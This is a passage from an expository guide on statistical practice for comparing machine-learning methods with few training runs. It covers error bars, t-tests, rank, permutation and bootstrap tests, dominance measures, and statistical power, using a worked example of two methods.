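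The mistake comes from adding the two bars. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the 95% limit for the difference is √(1.0² + 1.0²) = 1.41. Any difference above 1.41 is significant, but the bars stop overlapping only when the means are 2.0 apart.

How much overlap matters depends on what the bars show and on the number of runs. Suppose two methods have the same observed SD and n runs each. The SE of the difference between their means is SD · √(2/n). When ±SD bars just touch, the means are two SDs apart, and dividing by the SE of the difference gives

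t = 2 · SD / ( SD · √(2/n) ) = √(2n).

For five runs, t is 3.16, which gives a p-value of 0.013 with 8 degrees of freedom, four from each method. The same calculation gives the following p-values for the other bars.

| Bars that just touch | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±SE | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| ±SD | 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.0003 |
| 95% intervals | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

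A gap between ±SE bars therefore doesn't establish that a difference is significant, and a difference can be significant even when ±SD bars or 95% intervals from five runs overlap. If the two SDs differ, the p-value for touching ±SD bars is somewhat larger than the one in the table.

The same ten scores from methods A and B can look like a clear win or a tie, depending on which error bars the researcher draws. The ±SE bars don't overlap, since A's ends at 84.53 and B's starts at 84.79. The ±SD bars overlap between 84.60 and 84.77, and the 95% intervals overlap between 84.52 and 84.87.

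A safer rule for ±SE bars, given in *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs*, is that two means more than about three SEs apart differ significantly at the 5% level if each is based on at least ten measurements. With five runs each, the threshold rises to 3.3 SEs. The gap of 0.60 points between A and B is 3.5 times their average SE, so it passes narrowly, but a formal test is a better basis for a claim than a rule for reading graphs.

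Overlap between error bars means even less when the measurements come in matched pairs. The University of Edinburgh note gives the example of a model whose error is 0.1 lower than another's on every one of 1,000 test cases. The SE of each model's average could be 0.5, so the bars would overlap almost completely, but the first model would almost certainly be better.

### A threshold of two SDs

Some researchers set a threshold in SDs instead of calculating a p-value. In *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026) trained networks that compress the outlines of inkjet droplets into a few numbers. They trained every model with three seeds and called a difference between two configurations significant only if it exceeded twice their pooled SD.

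The rule's threshold is a difference of two pooled SDs, which is where ±SD bars touch if the two SDs are equal. With three runs each, that difference gives a p-value of 0.07, so the rule is slightly more lenient than the usual 5% level, which would require a difference of 2.27 pooled SDs. Hashemi and colleagues were right to calculate the SD with n − 1. Dividing by n instead would make the SD from three runs smaller by a factor of 1.22, and the threshold would then correspond to a p-value of about 0.12.

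Their main result doesn't depend on the exact threshold. They scored how well groups of droplets in the compressed representation matched groups based on the droplets' shapes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a term that keeps similar shapes close together raised the score from 0.063 ± 0.059 to 0.781 ± 0.049, a difference of 13 pooled SDs. They also reported several smaller differences as null results, including some that had looked decisive with a single seed.

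A threshold in SDs is flawed because it becomes stricter as the number of runs grows. A difference of two pooled SDs has a p-value of 0.013 with five runs of each method and 0.0003 with ten. If two methods really differed by one SD, they would usually fail to meet the two-SD threshold even with 100 runs of each, although the difference would then be about seven times its SE.

Hashemi and colleagues add that three seeds can show that there is no large effect, but not that there is no effect at all. The effect does have to be large, because with three runs each, the 95% interval for the difference extends 2.27 pooled SDs to either side of the observed value. Even if the two means were identical, a true difference of two SDs would remain plausible.

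### Scores that do not follow a bell curve

The intervals and p-values above assume normally distributed scores. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) tested this assumption in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, on 59 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, using 100 different seeds for each algorithm on each task. Each run's score was its average reward over all of training.

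Some of the score distributions looked roughly normal, others had a long tail on one side, and some had two peaks. Tanaka and Mahmood applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, whose null hypothesis is that the data come from a normal distribution. Only about 32% of the distributions were compatible with normality at the 5% level. A researcher with five runs would seldom notice that the scores aren't normally distributed, because the test has very little power with so few scores.

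On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored close to zero. The mean ± SD range did not reach down to these runs, so a reader would not have learned of them. As a simplified example, suppose 70% of runs score 800 out of 1,000 and the other 30% score 0. The mean is 560 and the SD is 367, so the range is 193 to 927. It leaves out every failed run, extends well above the best score and is centred on a score that no run comes near.

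With five runs, there is a 17% chance that none of them fails. The researcher would then report a mean of 800 and an SD of zero, with no sign that runs can fail. In this example, the 95% confidence interval contains the true mean of 560 in only 83% of experiments, because it misses whenever all five runs succeed and in the rare case that all five fail.

Tanaka and Mahmood make a similar complaint about learning curves, which show the score as training progresses. The usual graph plots the mean of all runs at each moment with a shaded band around it. When some runs succeed and others fail, the mean curve lies between the two groups and doesn't match any run.

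Their results apply more to reinforcement learning than to other kinds of training. In the same study, image classifiers varied much less between runs, and none of those runs collapsed. Bouthillier and colleagues also found that scores on four of five tasks were close to normally distributed. The mean and SD are probably an adequate summary for a classifier like method A, but five scores are too few to confirm this.

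### Percentile ranges and individual scores

Tanaka and Mahmood propose to replace the SD with a range of percentiles. The 5th percentile is the score that 5% of runs fall below, and the 95th is the score that 95% fall below. The distance between them covers the middle 90% of runs, whatever the shape of the distribution. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide it by the range of possible scores:

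percentile range = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score).

Where they couldn't work out the possible scores, they used the highest and lowest scores they had observed. They chose 90% as a compromise, since a narrower range could leave out the failures and a wider one would depend on one or two extreme runs. They admit the choice has no deeper justification.

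They used the measure to compare PPO and SAC with two newer algorithms, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn to predict the effects of their actions. On 21 tasks that all four could learn at least partly, the average range was 29% of the scale for PPO, 20% for SAC, 18% for TD-MPC2 and 12% for TD-MPC. It never exceeded 5% in their image classification and other supervised experiments.

However, the average SDs put the four algorithms in the same order: 11.2% of the scale for PPO, 6.6% for SAC, 6.3% for TD-MPC2 and 4.0% for TD-MPC. So the SD was good enough to rank the algorithms by overall variability. The percentile range is more useful for single tasks, where it matters whether the spread comes from moderate variation or from a group of failures.

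Five runs are too few to estimate these percentiles. They usually include no score below the true 5th percentile, just as they usually miss a failure that affects one run in twenty. The chance that the lowest and highest of five scores enclose the whole middle 90% is about 4%. On average, the range between them covers two thirds of the distribution, and it takes 19 runs for that average to reach 90%. A program will still return a 5th percentile for five scores, but it does so by interpolating between the lowest two. For method A, a common formula gives 83.86, barely above the minimum of 83.8.

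A tolerance interval deals with this by widening the range when there are few runs, so that it covers a chosen share of the distribution with a chosen confidence. Tanaka and Mahmood find it harder to interpret than a simple percentile range. It is also very wide with five runs. Even if scores are normally distributed, the interval must extend about 4.3 SDs on either side of the mean to cover 90% of runs with 95% confidence, which is ±1.8 points for method A.

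Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their measure depends on having enough runs, but they still prefer it to the SD with as few as five, because it stays closer to the observed spread. That is true, but with five runs it is simpler to print all the scores. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend something similar for learning curves, which is to plot every run faintly and highlight the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

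Five scores fit easily in a table or an appendix. Scores of 800, 800, 0, 800 and 800 show that one run fell far below four identical ones, which a reader can't tell from "640 ± 358". Individual scores also let readers calculate the SE or a confidence interval, run a different test, or combine the results with later runs. If the paper also lists the seeds, readers can match the runs of two methods that shared a seed or a data split.

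### What NeurIPS asks of error bars

In its handbook for authors, NeurIPS (2026) makes its checklist compulsory, and the conference rejects papers without one before review. The item on statistical significance in the NeurIPS checklist guidelines covers error bars, confidence intervals and tests, at least for the experiments behind a paper's main claims. Besides naming the sources of variation and saying whether a bar is an SD or an SE, authors should follow these points:

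- explain how they calculated the bars, for example with a formula, a library function or the bootstrap
- state their assumptions, such as normally distributed errors
- say so if the bars show one sigma, meaning one SD or one SE
- prefer a two-sigma bar to a claim of 96% confidence if they have not verified that the errors are normal
- avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values when the distribution is lopsided

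If five runs have error rates of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1.8%, their mean is 0.5% and their SD is 0.73%. An error bar of one SD would extend down to −0.23%, but an error rate can't be negative.

The guidelines also let authors answer "no" to the item if they give a good reason, such as that error bars would have required too much computation. Recht (2025) writes in *Standard error of what now* that the detailed wording dates from 2024, when the conference expanded an earlier version "due to some unknown person's lobbying".

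The advice on two-sigma bars is sensible because it keeps authors from stating a confidence level they can't support. But two SEs from five runs give only 88% confidence even when the scores are normal, and the item omits the number of runs. Without that number, readers can't convert an SD into an SE or choose the right value of t. A caption for the example could read: "Mean ± SD (n − 1) of five runs with different seeds, using one data split and one round of tuning; individual scores in the appendix."

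## Testing whether one method outperforms another on five runs

Method B's mean is 0.60 points higher than method A's, a gap just large enough to be significant by the rule of thumb for error bars. Several formal tests are available, and the p-value for the example's ten scores ranges from 0.04 to 0.25 depending on which one researchers choose.

### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test divides the difference between the two means by the standard error of that difference:

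t = (x̄_B − x̄_A) / √( s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B ),

where s is a method's SD and n its number of runs. In the example the variances are 0.183 for A and 0.113 for B. The standard error is √(0.183/5 + 0.113/5) = 0.243, and t is 0.60 / 0.243 = 2.47.

If the methods are equally good and their scores follow a normal distribution, t approximately follows a t distribution. The width of this distribution depends on the degrees of freedom:

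ν = ( s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B )² / ( (s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) ).

For A and B this gives 0.0592² / (0.0366²/4 + 0.0226²/4) = 7.6. With five runs each, ν is always between 4 and 8. It is 8 when the two SDs are equal and falls towards 4 when nearly all the variation comes from one method.

If the two methods had equal true means, t with 7.6 degrees of freedom would be at least 2.47 away from zero about 4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.04. At the same degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.33, so the interval is 0.60 ± 2.33 · 0.243, or 0.03 to 1.17 points.

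Student's t-test assumes that both methods have the same true SD. With equal numbers of runs, it gives the same t as Welch's test but always uses 8 degrees of freedom, which makes the p-value 0.039. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, prefer Welch's test because two different algorithms rarely have the same SD. Both tests need only the means, SDs and numbers of runs, so readers can apply them to a published table.

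Every test in this section treats the five runs as independent and so ignores the luck of the tuning they share.

### Tests that use ranks or relabelling

The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It compares every run of B with every run of A, giving 25 pairs. B's three best runs beat all five runs of A, its run at 84.7 beats four, and its run at 84.5 beats three, so B wins 22 of the 25.

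If the methods do not differ, any five of the ten scores are equally likely to be B's. There are 252 ways to choose five scores from ten. In seven of them, B wins at least 22 of the 25 pairings, and in another seven it wins at most three. The p-value for B's 22 wins is therefore 14/252 = 0.056. With 23 wins it would have been 8/252 = 0.032.

A permutation test goes through the same 252 relabellings but compares the means, so it also uses the sizes of the differences. In the example, 14 of the 252 give a gap of at least 0.60 points in either direction, so the p-value is again 0.056.

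Six of those 14 labellings, including the true one, give a gap of exactly 0.60. They count because they are as extreme as the observed gap. A program that counts only larger gaps would report 8/252 = 0.032 and wrongly make the difference appear significant.

### Pairing runs by seed

A paired t-test uses the difference between the two methods for each seed. In the example, B minus A is 0.9, −0.1, 1.5, −0.2 and 0.9. The mean is still 0.60, but the SD of these differences is 0.73 and the standard error is 0.73/√5 = 0.33. This gives t = 1.84 with 4 degrees of freedom, a p-value of 0.14 and a 95% interval from −0.30 to 1.50.

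The paired result is weaker because of how the scores line up. The variance of a difference is

Var(B − A) = Var(B) + Var(A) − 2 · Cov(A, B).

Pairing helps when both methods tend to do well on the same runs, because the covariance is then positive. Here the correlation is −0.81, since A did well on the seeds where B did badly, and this raises the variance of the differences from 0.30 to 0.53. The pattern has no obvious cause, and five pairs of unrelated scores show a correlation this far from zero about 9% of the time.

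With five runs per method, pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom from about 8 to 4, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.31 to 2.78. If the methods have equal SDs and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r), so it narrows the interval only if r is above about 0.3.

Using the same seed for both methods rarely produces such a correlation. The same random numbers give networks of different shapes unrelated initial weights, and Summers and Dinneen's experiments showed that training amplifies even the smallest difference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) reports that the correlation was quite small even when the same algorithm ran twice with each of 100 seeds.

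Shared data splits are a better reason to pair. In an earlier example, the seed accounted for 50% of the variance σ², the data split for 40% and the tuning for 10%. If each of the five runs uses a new split, both methods train on the same five splits, and an easy split helps both equally, the effect of the split cancels in each difference. The standard error falls from 0.60σ to 0.45σ, and the half-width of the 95% interval falls from 1.38σ to 1.24σ, even though pairing leaves fewer degrees of freedom.

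Bouthillier and colleagues advise researchers to pair runs when in doubt, because pairing does no harm even when it does not help. This is nearly true for the 29 or more runs they have in mind, but pairing reduces the degrees of freedom, which matters with only five runs.

Davis and Frank (2021), in *Revisiting Batch Norm Initialization*, had enough runs that the choice between a paired t-test and Welch's test mattered little. They changed the starting values used in batch normalization and trained 15 networks per setting, with seeds 1 to 15. In one of their closest comparisons on CIFAR-10, the new version scored 89.81 ± 0.46 (mean ± SD) and the standard one 89.44 ± 0.45. They found this difference significant with a paired t-test, and Welch's test on the published means and SDs leads to the same conclusion.

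### Why to choose the test in advance

The table lists the results for A and B. The sign-flip test in the last row is a permutation test for paired results. It assumes that each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign, and counts how many of the 32 combinations of signs give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one.

| Test | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | t = 2.47, 8 degrees of freedom | 0.039 |
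| Welch's t-test | t = 2.47, 7.6 degrees of freedom | 0.041 |
| Mann–Whitney test | B wins 22 of 25 pairings | 0.056 |
| Permutation test | 14 of 252 relabellings | 0.056 |
| Paired t-test | t = 1.84, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.14 |
| Sign-flip test | 8 of 32 sign combinations | 0.25 |

The first four p-values are so close that they provide nearly the same evidence, although only two are below 0.05. The last two are higher because the paired results are negatively correlated.

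A researcher who runs several tests and reports only the lowest p-value will get false positives more than 5% of the time. With three independent tests at the 5% level, the rate would be 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. Tests on the same scores tend to agree, so the actual rate is between 5% and 14%.

The tests in the table are two-sided, so they count large differences in either direction. A one-sided test counts only those in favour of B. This halves the p-value when B is ahead, and would reduce the Mann–Whitney result to 0.028. Davis and Frank used one-sided tests. A one-sided test is legitimate if the researcher chooses it before seeing the scores and would treat B the same way whether it was much worse than the other method or equally good.

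Welch's test is the natural choice for comparing A and B. All ten runs use the same data split, so runs with the same seed share nothing extra except the seed number. The researcher therefore has no reason to pair them, and she can know this before training.

### The smallest p-value a test can reach

Tests that count rearrangements can't give arbitrarily small p-values, because the number of rearrangements is limited. With five runs of each method, the most extreme result is that every run of one method beats every run of the other. This happens in two of the 252 possible relabellings, one for each direction, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. With five pairs of runs, the most extreme result is that all five differences have the same sign. This happens in two of the 32 possible sign assignments, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

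| Runs per method | Smallest p-value, unpaired | Smallest p-value, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 2/70 = 0.029 | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| 5 | 2/252 = 0.008 | 2/32 = 0.0625 |
| 6 | 2/924 = 0.002 | 2/64 = 0.031 |

A two-sided sign-flip test on five pairs can therefore never be significant at the 5% level, even if one method scores 40 points higher every time. The same is true of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which flips the signs of ranks instead of the differences.

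This limit fully explains a result in *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025). Du proposes a cautious procedure for small improvements, which trains both methods with the same three seeds and claims an improvement only if a bootstrap confidence interval for the mean difference lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05. Du tried this on six real modifications of image and text classifiers, with average gains of 0.6 to 1.8 points, and the procedure never found a significant improvement.

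The test could not have found a significant difference, since the smallest possible p-value with three pairs is 0.25. In five of the six comparisons, the modified version won with all three seeds, and the p-values were 0.24 or 0.25. The values of 0.24 occur because Du's program estimates the p-value from randomly drawn signs instead of checking all eight combinations. Du acknowledges that the test is very conservative with three seeds and considers this a useful safeguard. But the test rejects every improvement, whatever its size, so it does not separate weak evidence from strong evidence.

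Du also expects the procedure to detect moderate differences with five or more seeds, but it needs at least six. With exactly five, the smallest p-value is above 0.05, so a method could pass only through a lucky draw of signs.

The condition on the interval has the opposite weakness. If all three differences are positive, every resampled mean is positive too, so the interval lies above zero. For two equally good methods, this happens by luck one time in eight.

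Du also applied Welch's test, which gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003 for the two text classifiers, and considers these too optimistic. The experiment can't show whether they were false positives. As a control, Du compared a method with itself but used the same seeds for both copies, so each pair of runs had identical scores and no test could have produced a false positive. A proper control would have used different seeds for the two copies.

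### An algorithm that differs from itself

Several groups have run such controls in reinforcement learning. Henderson and colleagues (2017) describe the best-known one in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained the TRPO algorithm ten times to make a simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, run, changing only the seed. They then split the ten runs into two groups of five and compared them as if they came from different algorithms. The groups' average learning curves were far apart, and they report t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

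These figures are averages over the whole of training, not the result of one test on ten final scores. In such a test, a t of −9.09 would give a far smaller p-value. The figures also describe only one way of dividing the runs. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will always produce groups that look very different. Putting the five best of ten typical normal scores in one group and the five worst in the other gives a t of about 4.2. The comparison shows that two averages of five runs can differ greatly by chance, but not how often this happens.

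In a similar case in 2018, Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs on Half-Cheetah, both using the same algorithm, DDPG, and the same code. Welch's test still gave a p-value of 0.031, lower than the one for methods A and B.

Even when two methods are equally good, a correct test at the 5% level finds a significant difference in about one of every twenty comparisons, so a single false positive is unremarkable. To estimate the actual rate, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them at random and tested each pair of groups. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave somewhat more than 5% false positives, and a bootstrap test gave around 10%. They suspect Welch's rate was too high because the scores seemed to form two clusters instead of a bell curve.

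*GEP-PG* (2018) describes the same kind of check with larger groups. The researchers ran DDPG 40 times on a task where a car has to climb a hill, then randomly split the runs into two groups of 20, repeating the split 1,000 times. The t-test never found a difference, and the bootstrap test found one in at most 5.1% of the splits. Twenty runs per group were enough to keep false alarms rare here. But a well-calibrated t-test should sometimes find a difference by chance, so the rate of zero may mean that a few extreme runs dominated the SDs.

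### Six tests compared

In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues compared six tests more systematically: the two t-tests, the Mann–Whitney test, a t-test on ranks, the permutation test and the bootstrap test. They drew scores from a normal distribution, a skewed one and one with two peaks. They also used real scores from 192 runs each of two reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC and TD3. In every comparison, they shifted the distributions to have equal centres, so any significant difference was a false positive.

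The bootstrap test had far too many false positives unless there were more than about 40 runs per method. The permutation test and the t-test on ranks also did badly with fewer than five runs. Welch's test did best. Its false-positive rate rose to about 10% with a skewed distribution, and was too high with fewer than ten runs when one distribution had two peaks. But it was always slightly lower than the rate for Student's test.

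Welch's test is fairly robust to non-normal scores, partly because a mean of five scores is closer to normally distributed than a single score is. Also, if both methods' scores are equally lopsided, the lopsidedness cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other, so the difference is symmetric. It doesn't cancel when only one method has a long tail or when one tail is much longer, and in these cases Welch's test had too many false positives. Colas and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for such cases, such as 0.01, which the difference between A and B would not meet.

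The Mann–Whitney test did worst when one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric. Its false positive rate was very high and rose with the number of runs. Colas and colleagues conclude that following the usual advice to switch to rank tests when scores are not normal can make errors more likely.

Many of these rejections are not really errors, however, because two methods with equal medians, as in the simulation, can still differ in how often one beats the other. For example, if a method's scores have a long upper tail, its good runs lie far above its median and its bad runs only slightly below, so it wins more than half of the pairings against a symmetric competitor. The Mann–Whitney test detects this difference, more reliably with more runs, but a rejection does not show that the medians or means differ.

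The permutation test's poor results have another explanation, probably a programming error. With two runs of each method there are only six relabellings, so the p-value can't be below 2/6, yet in the simulations the test often found differences with two runs. The program probably left out relabellings that tie with the observed one, the error described earlier. With five runs, this error only raises the false positive rate from 4.8% to 5.6%, unless several relabellings tie. The warning of Colas and colleagues against permutation tests on fewer than ten runs therefore does not apply to a correct program.

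### Why the bootstrap fails on few runs

The bootstrap test draws five scores at random from A's five, allowing repeats, does the same for B, and records the difference between the two means. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form a 95% confidence interval, and the difference between A and B is significant if the interval excludes zero.

With few runs, the bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. First, the resampled scores vary around the mean of the five observed scores, so their variance corresponds to dividing by n instead of n − 1. With five runs, this shrinks the standard error by 11%. Second, the bootstrap does not account for uncertainty in the SD. Its interval extends about 1.96 of the smaller standard errors to either side, which equals 1.75 ordinary standard errors, while a t-test would use 2.31. For normally distributed scores, this produces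 about 12% false positives, consistent with the rate of around 10% that Colas and colleagues measured. For A and B, the bootstrap interval runs from about 0.17 to 1.03 points, which makes the evidence look stronger than Welch's interval does.

With two runs of each method, the bootstrap test is significant whenever both runs of one method beat both runs of the other. Two equally good methods produce this result a third of the time.

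The tests can give different results, as they did in a comparison of two variants of DDPG. With five runs each, the means were 3,523 and 4,905 and the SDs 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1, while the bootstrap interval excluded zero. When Colas and colleagues used ten runs of each variant, Welch's p-value was 0.0037. The bootstrap test was apparently right, but a test that produces too many false positives will also detect more of the real differences.

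The simulations are evidence against using the bootstrap on small samples. Ulmer and colleagues list it as an option for them because it does not assume a particular distribution, but with five runs it relies on the five scores to represent the whole distribution, which is a worse assumption than normality. Colas and colleagues first recommended at least 20 runs for the bootstrap and later 50.

### The probability that one method beats the other

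A difference in means can be hard to judge without knowing how much scores vary. Bouthillier and colleagues propose reporting the probability that one run of B scores higher than one run of A. If the methods are equal, this probability is 0.5. They suggest 0.75 as the threshold for a meaningful improvement, because it separated chance fluctuations well from typical published improvements on their five tasks. If scores are normally distributed with equal SDs, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference of 0.95 SDs between the means.

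To estimate the probability, the researcher matches the runs by seed and counts how often B wins. In the example, B wins with three of the five seeds, which gives 0.60. But when the runs have nothing in common, the matching is arbitrary. Matching by seed happens to give B the fewest possible wins here, and other ways of matching the same ten scores give it four or five. The Mann–Whitney test avoids this problem by using all 25 pairings. B wins 22 of them, which gives 22/25 = 0.88.

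Bouthillier and colleagues calculate a bootstrap interval for the probability that B outperforms A. They accept B as better if the lower limit is above 0.5 and the upper limit is above 0.75. The second condition is weak because it requires only that the data do not rule out a meaningful improvement.

With five matched pairs, B passes the rule only if it wins all five. If it wins four, the lower limit of the interval is 0.4 and B fails. If it wins all five, every resample also consists of five wins, so the interval shrinks to the single value 1.0. When the two methods are equal, B wins all five by luck in one of 32 comparisons. Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that a reliable decision at the 0.75 level takes 29 runs.

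Bouthillier and colleagues tested their rule in simulations with 50 runs per method. It gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of the meaningful improvements. Comparing single runs gave about 10% false positives and missed 75%. Comparing the averages missed about 90%, but only because they required a fixed gap of two SDs. As they point out, a t-test adjusts the required gap to the number of runs, so the simulations do not show that their rule is better than Welch's test.

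The probability is easy to understand and does not depend on the scale of the score, but it does not measure the size of an improvement. If scores hardly vary between runs, a method that is better by 0.02 points can win almost every time.

### Almost stochastic order

A method can have a higher mean than another even though its worst runs are worse than the other's. *Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) criticizes Welch's test for comparing only means and for assuming normally distributed scores, and proposes comparing the whole distributions instead.

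One way to compare two methods is by stochastic order. Method B is stochastically larger than method A if B's score is at least as high as A's at every percentile, so that B's worst runs do at least as well as A's worst, its middle runs at least as well as A's middle runs, and so on. This requirement is strict. Matrán and co-authors explain that data cannot prove statistically that it holds, but can provide evidence that any violations are slight.

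Almost stochastic order measures the violations. With equal numbers of runs, one sorts both sets of scores and subtracts A's score from B's at each rank. The violation index is

ε = (sum of squared differences at the ranks where B is lower) / (sum of squared differences at all ranks).

ε is 0 if B is higher at every rank, 1 if A is, and 0.5 if neither has the advantage. In the example, the differences between the sorted scores (B minus A), from worst to best, are 0.7, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. All are positive, so ε is 0. If B's worst run had scored 83.5 instead of 84.5, the first difference would have been −0.3 and ε would have been 0.09/1.46 = 0.06.

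Five scores give only a rough estimate of ε, so the test adds a safety margin. It uses a bootstrap to estimate the standard deviation of ε, then adds 1.645 times that value to the estimate of ε. If the total is below 0.5, B counts as better, and a total closer to zero means a clearer advantage.

Dror and colleagues applied the test to 510 comparisons that Reimers and Gurevych had made between language models. With it, they could identify a better method in every comparison. One method had both a higher mean and a lower SD in 49% of the comparisons, and strict stochastic order held in only 1%.

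They present the 100% as a sign of high power, but nobody knows how many of the 510 comparisons involved methods that really differed. A test that always finds a winner would also find one between two copies of the same method. According to the formula, the test should sometimes be inconclusive, because the safety margin can push the total above 0.5 in both directions. The 1% figure also doesn't count against the Mann–Whitney test, which requires only that one method win more than half of the pairings.

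With very few runs, the test has the same weakness as the bootstrap. If all of one method's runs beat all of the other's, the same is true in every resample. The estimated variation is then zero, and the test concludes that the first method is better at every percentile. With three runs each, this happens in 10% of comparisons between equal methods. The index is useful for describing large sets of runs, especially when the two methods fail in different ways. With five runs each, a plot of the ten scores gives the same information.

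### Intervals without a verdict

All these procedures classify a result as either significant or not significant. Ulmer and colleagues cite the common objection that this encourages researchers to publish only significant results. They describe two remedies, reporting the p-value as a continuous number and reporting the size of the effect.

The 95% confidence interval for B's advantage over A runs from 0.03 to 1.17 points, so the data are compatible with a negligible advantage and with one of more than a point. If half a point is the smallest difference that matters in practice, the five runs do not settle whether B is worth adopting, even though Welch's test is significant. A report could read: "B scored 0.60 points higher than A (95% interval 0.03 to 1.17; Welch's t-test, p = 0.04; five runs each after one round of tuning)."

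An interval is even more useful when the difference is not significant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* compares two algorithms for playing video games, SPR and DER. SPR's advantage was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but it was with more. Reporting "no improvement" after five runs would have been wrong, but a wide interval would have shown that SPR could still be better.

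Ulmer and colleagues also mention Bayesian analysis, which can directly give the probability that B is better than A. The researcher has to specify how the scores arise and which differences were plausible before the experiment. With only five runs per method, these assumptions can change this probability considerably, so a paper should state them and show how the result changes under different ones.

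## How large a difference five runs can detect

Method B's lead of 0.60 points was narrowly significant in Welch's t-test, but with five runs, the test would often miss a real advantage of that size. Power depends on the standardized difference, which is the difference between the two methods' means divided by the SD between runs. The pooled SD of A and B is √((0.183 + 0.113)/2) = 0.385 points, so B's observed lead is 0.60/0.385 = 1.56 SDs.

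### Power at different sizes

In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues measured power by simulation. They drew scores for two methods from normal distributions whose means differed by a chosen amount, tested the difference, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table shows how often Welch's test found the difference. The last row and the entries above 99% come from the standard formula for Student's t-test, which has nearly the same power.

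| Runs per method | True difference of 0.5 SD | 1 SD | 2 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | >99% |
| 50 | 69% | >99% | >99% |
| 100 | 94% | >99% | >99% |
| Runs needed for 80% power | 64 | 17 | 6 |

If B is better by one SD, a single run of B beats a single run of A 76% of the time, which is about what Bouthillier and colleagues consider a meaningful improvement. Yet an experiment with five runs per method fails to detect this difference almost three times out of four. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 2.0 SDs with five runs per method, 1.3 with ten and 0.9 with twenty.

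The detectable difference in points depends on the task. For Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, with an SD of 0.15 points, five runs can reliably detect a difference of 0.3 points. For methods A and B, the detectable difference is 0.8 points, and for the larger BERT model, with an SD of 2.24, it is 4.5 points.

The guide gives inconsistent figures for the number of runs needed. For a difference of two SDs, it recommends slightly more than 10 runs in one passage and 5 to 10 in another. For half an SD, the figures are more than 50 and about 100. The tables support 5 to 10 runs for two SDs and 50 to 100 for half an SD, in line with the exact values of 6 and 64.

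The guide's comparison of SAC and TD3, two reinforcement learning algorithms whose means differ by 0.93 SDs, has a more serious problem. According to the text, tests of means need 10 to 15 runs to detect this difference and rank-based tests need 15 to 20. But the column headings in the table behind these figures appear to be in the wrong order. The column labelled "t-test" shows zero power with two or three runs, as one would expect of the rank-based Mann–Whitney test. With the headings in the likely order, tests of means need 15 to 20 runs and rank-based tests need 10 to 15.

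The shape of the score distribution matters little with five runs. For a difference of one SD, Welch's test had a power of 23% when both methods' scores had two peaks and 40% when both had a long upper tail, compared with 27% for normal scores. The bootstrap test had a higher power, 46%, only because it gives too many significant results whether or not the methods differ.

A comparison can also rank two methods correctly without reaching significance. If B is better by half an SD, its mean over five runs is higher than A's in 79% of experiments. The ranking is much less reliable with several close competitors. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) compares five methods for recognizing images that belong to none of the classes a network has learned. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations per method, each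 with its own random choice of known and unknown classes. They then drew five results per method at random, noted which method had the highest average, and repeated this 10,000 times. Three of the methods each had a substantial chance of coming first. On one dataset and measure, each of the five methods, including the simple baseline, had a chance above 15%.

### Why significant gains are usually too large

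When power is low, the experiments that reach significance are mostly those in which luck enlarged the difference. With five runs each, Student's t-test requires an observed difference of

2.306 · √(2/5) = 1.46 pooled SDs,

where 2.306 is the critical value for 8 degrees of freedom. If B is truly better by 0.5 SDs, any significant result in its favour must therefore show a standardized difference at least 2.9 times too large. An honest researcher who reports every significant result exactly as measured will still exaggerate.

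The limit of 2.9 applies to the difference divided by the observed SD. When the observed SD happens to be below the true SD, a smaller difference in points can be significant. The next table therefore gives the average significant gain in true SDs, assuming normal scores and five runs per method.

| True difference | Average significant gain | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 1.5 SDs | 2.9 times |
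| 1 SD | 1.7 SDs | 1.7 times |
| 2 SDs | 2.2 SDs | 1.1 times |

With a true difference of 0.5 SDs, about 4% of significant results favour the worse method. Low power also makes a significant gain less likely to be real. Suppose half of all new methods are no better than their baselines and the other half are better by 0.5 SDs. The useless methods get a significant result in their favour 2.5% of the time and the useful ones about 10% of the time, so one in five significant gains comes from a useless method. If the useful methods were better by two SDs, the share would be about 3%.

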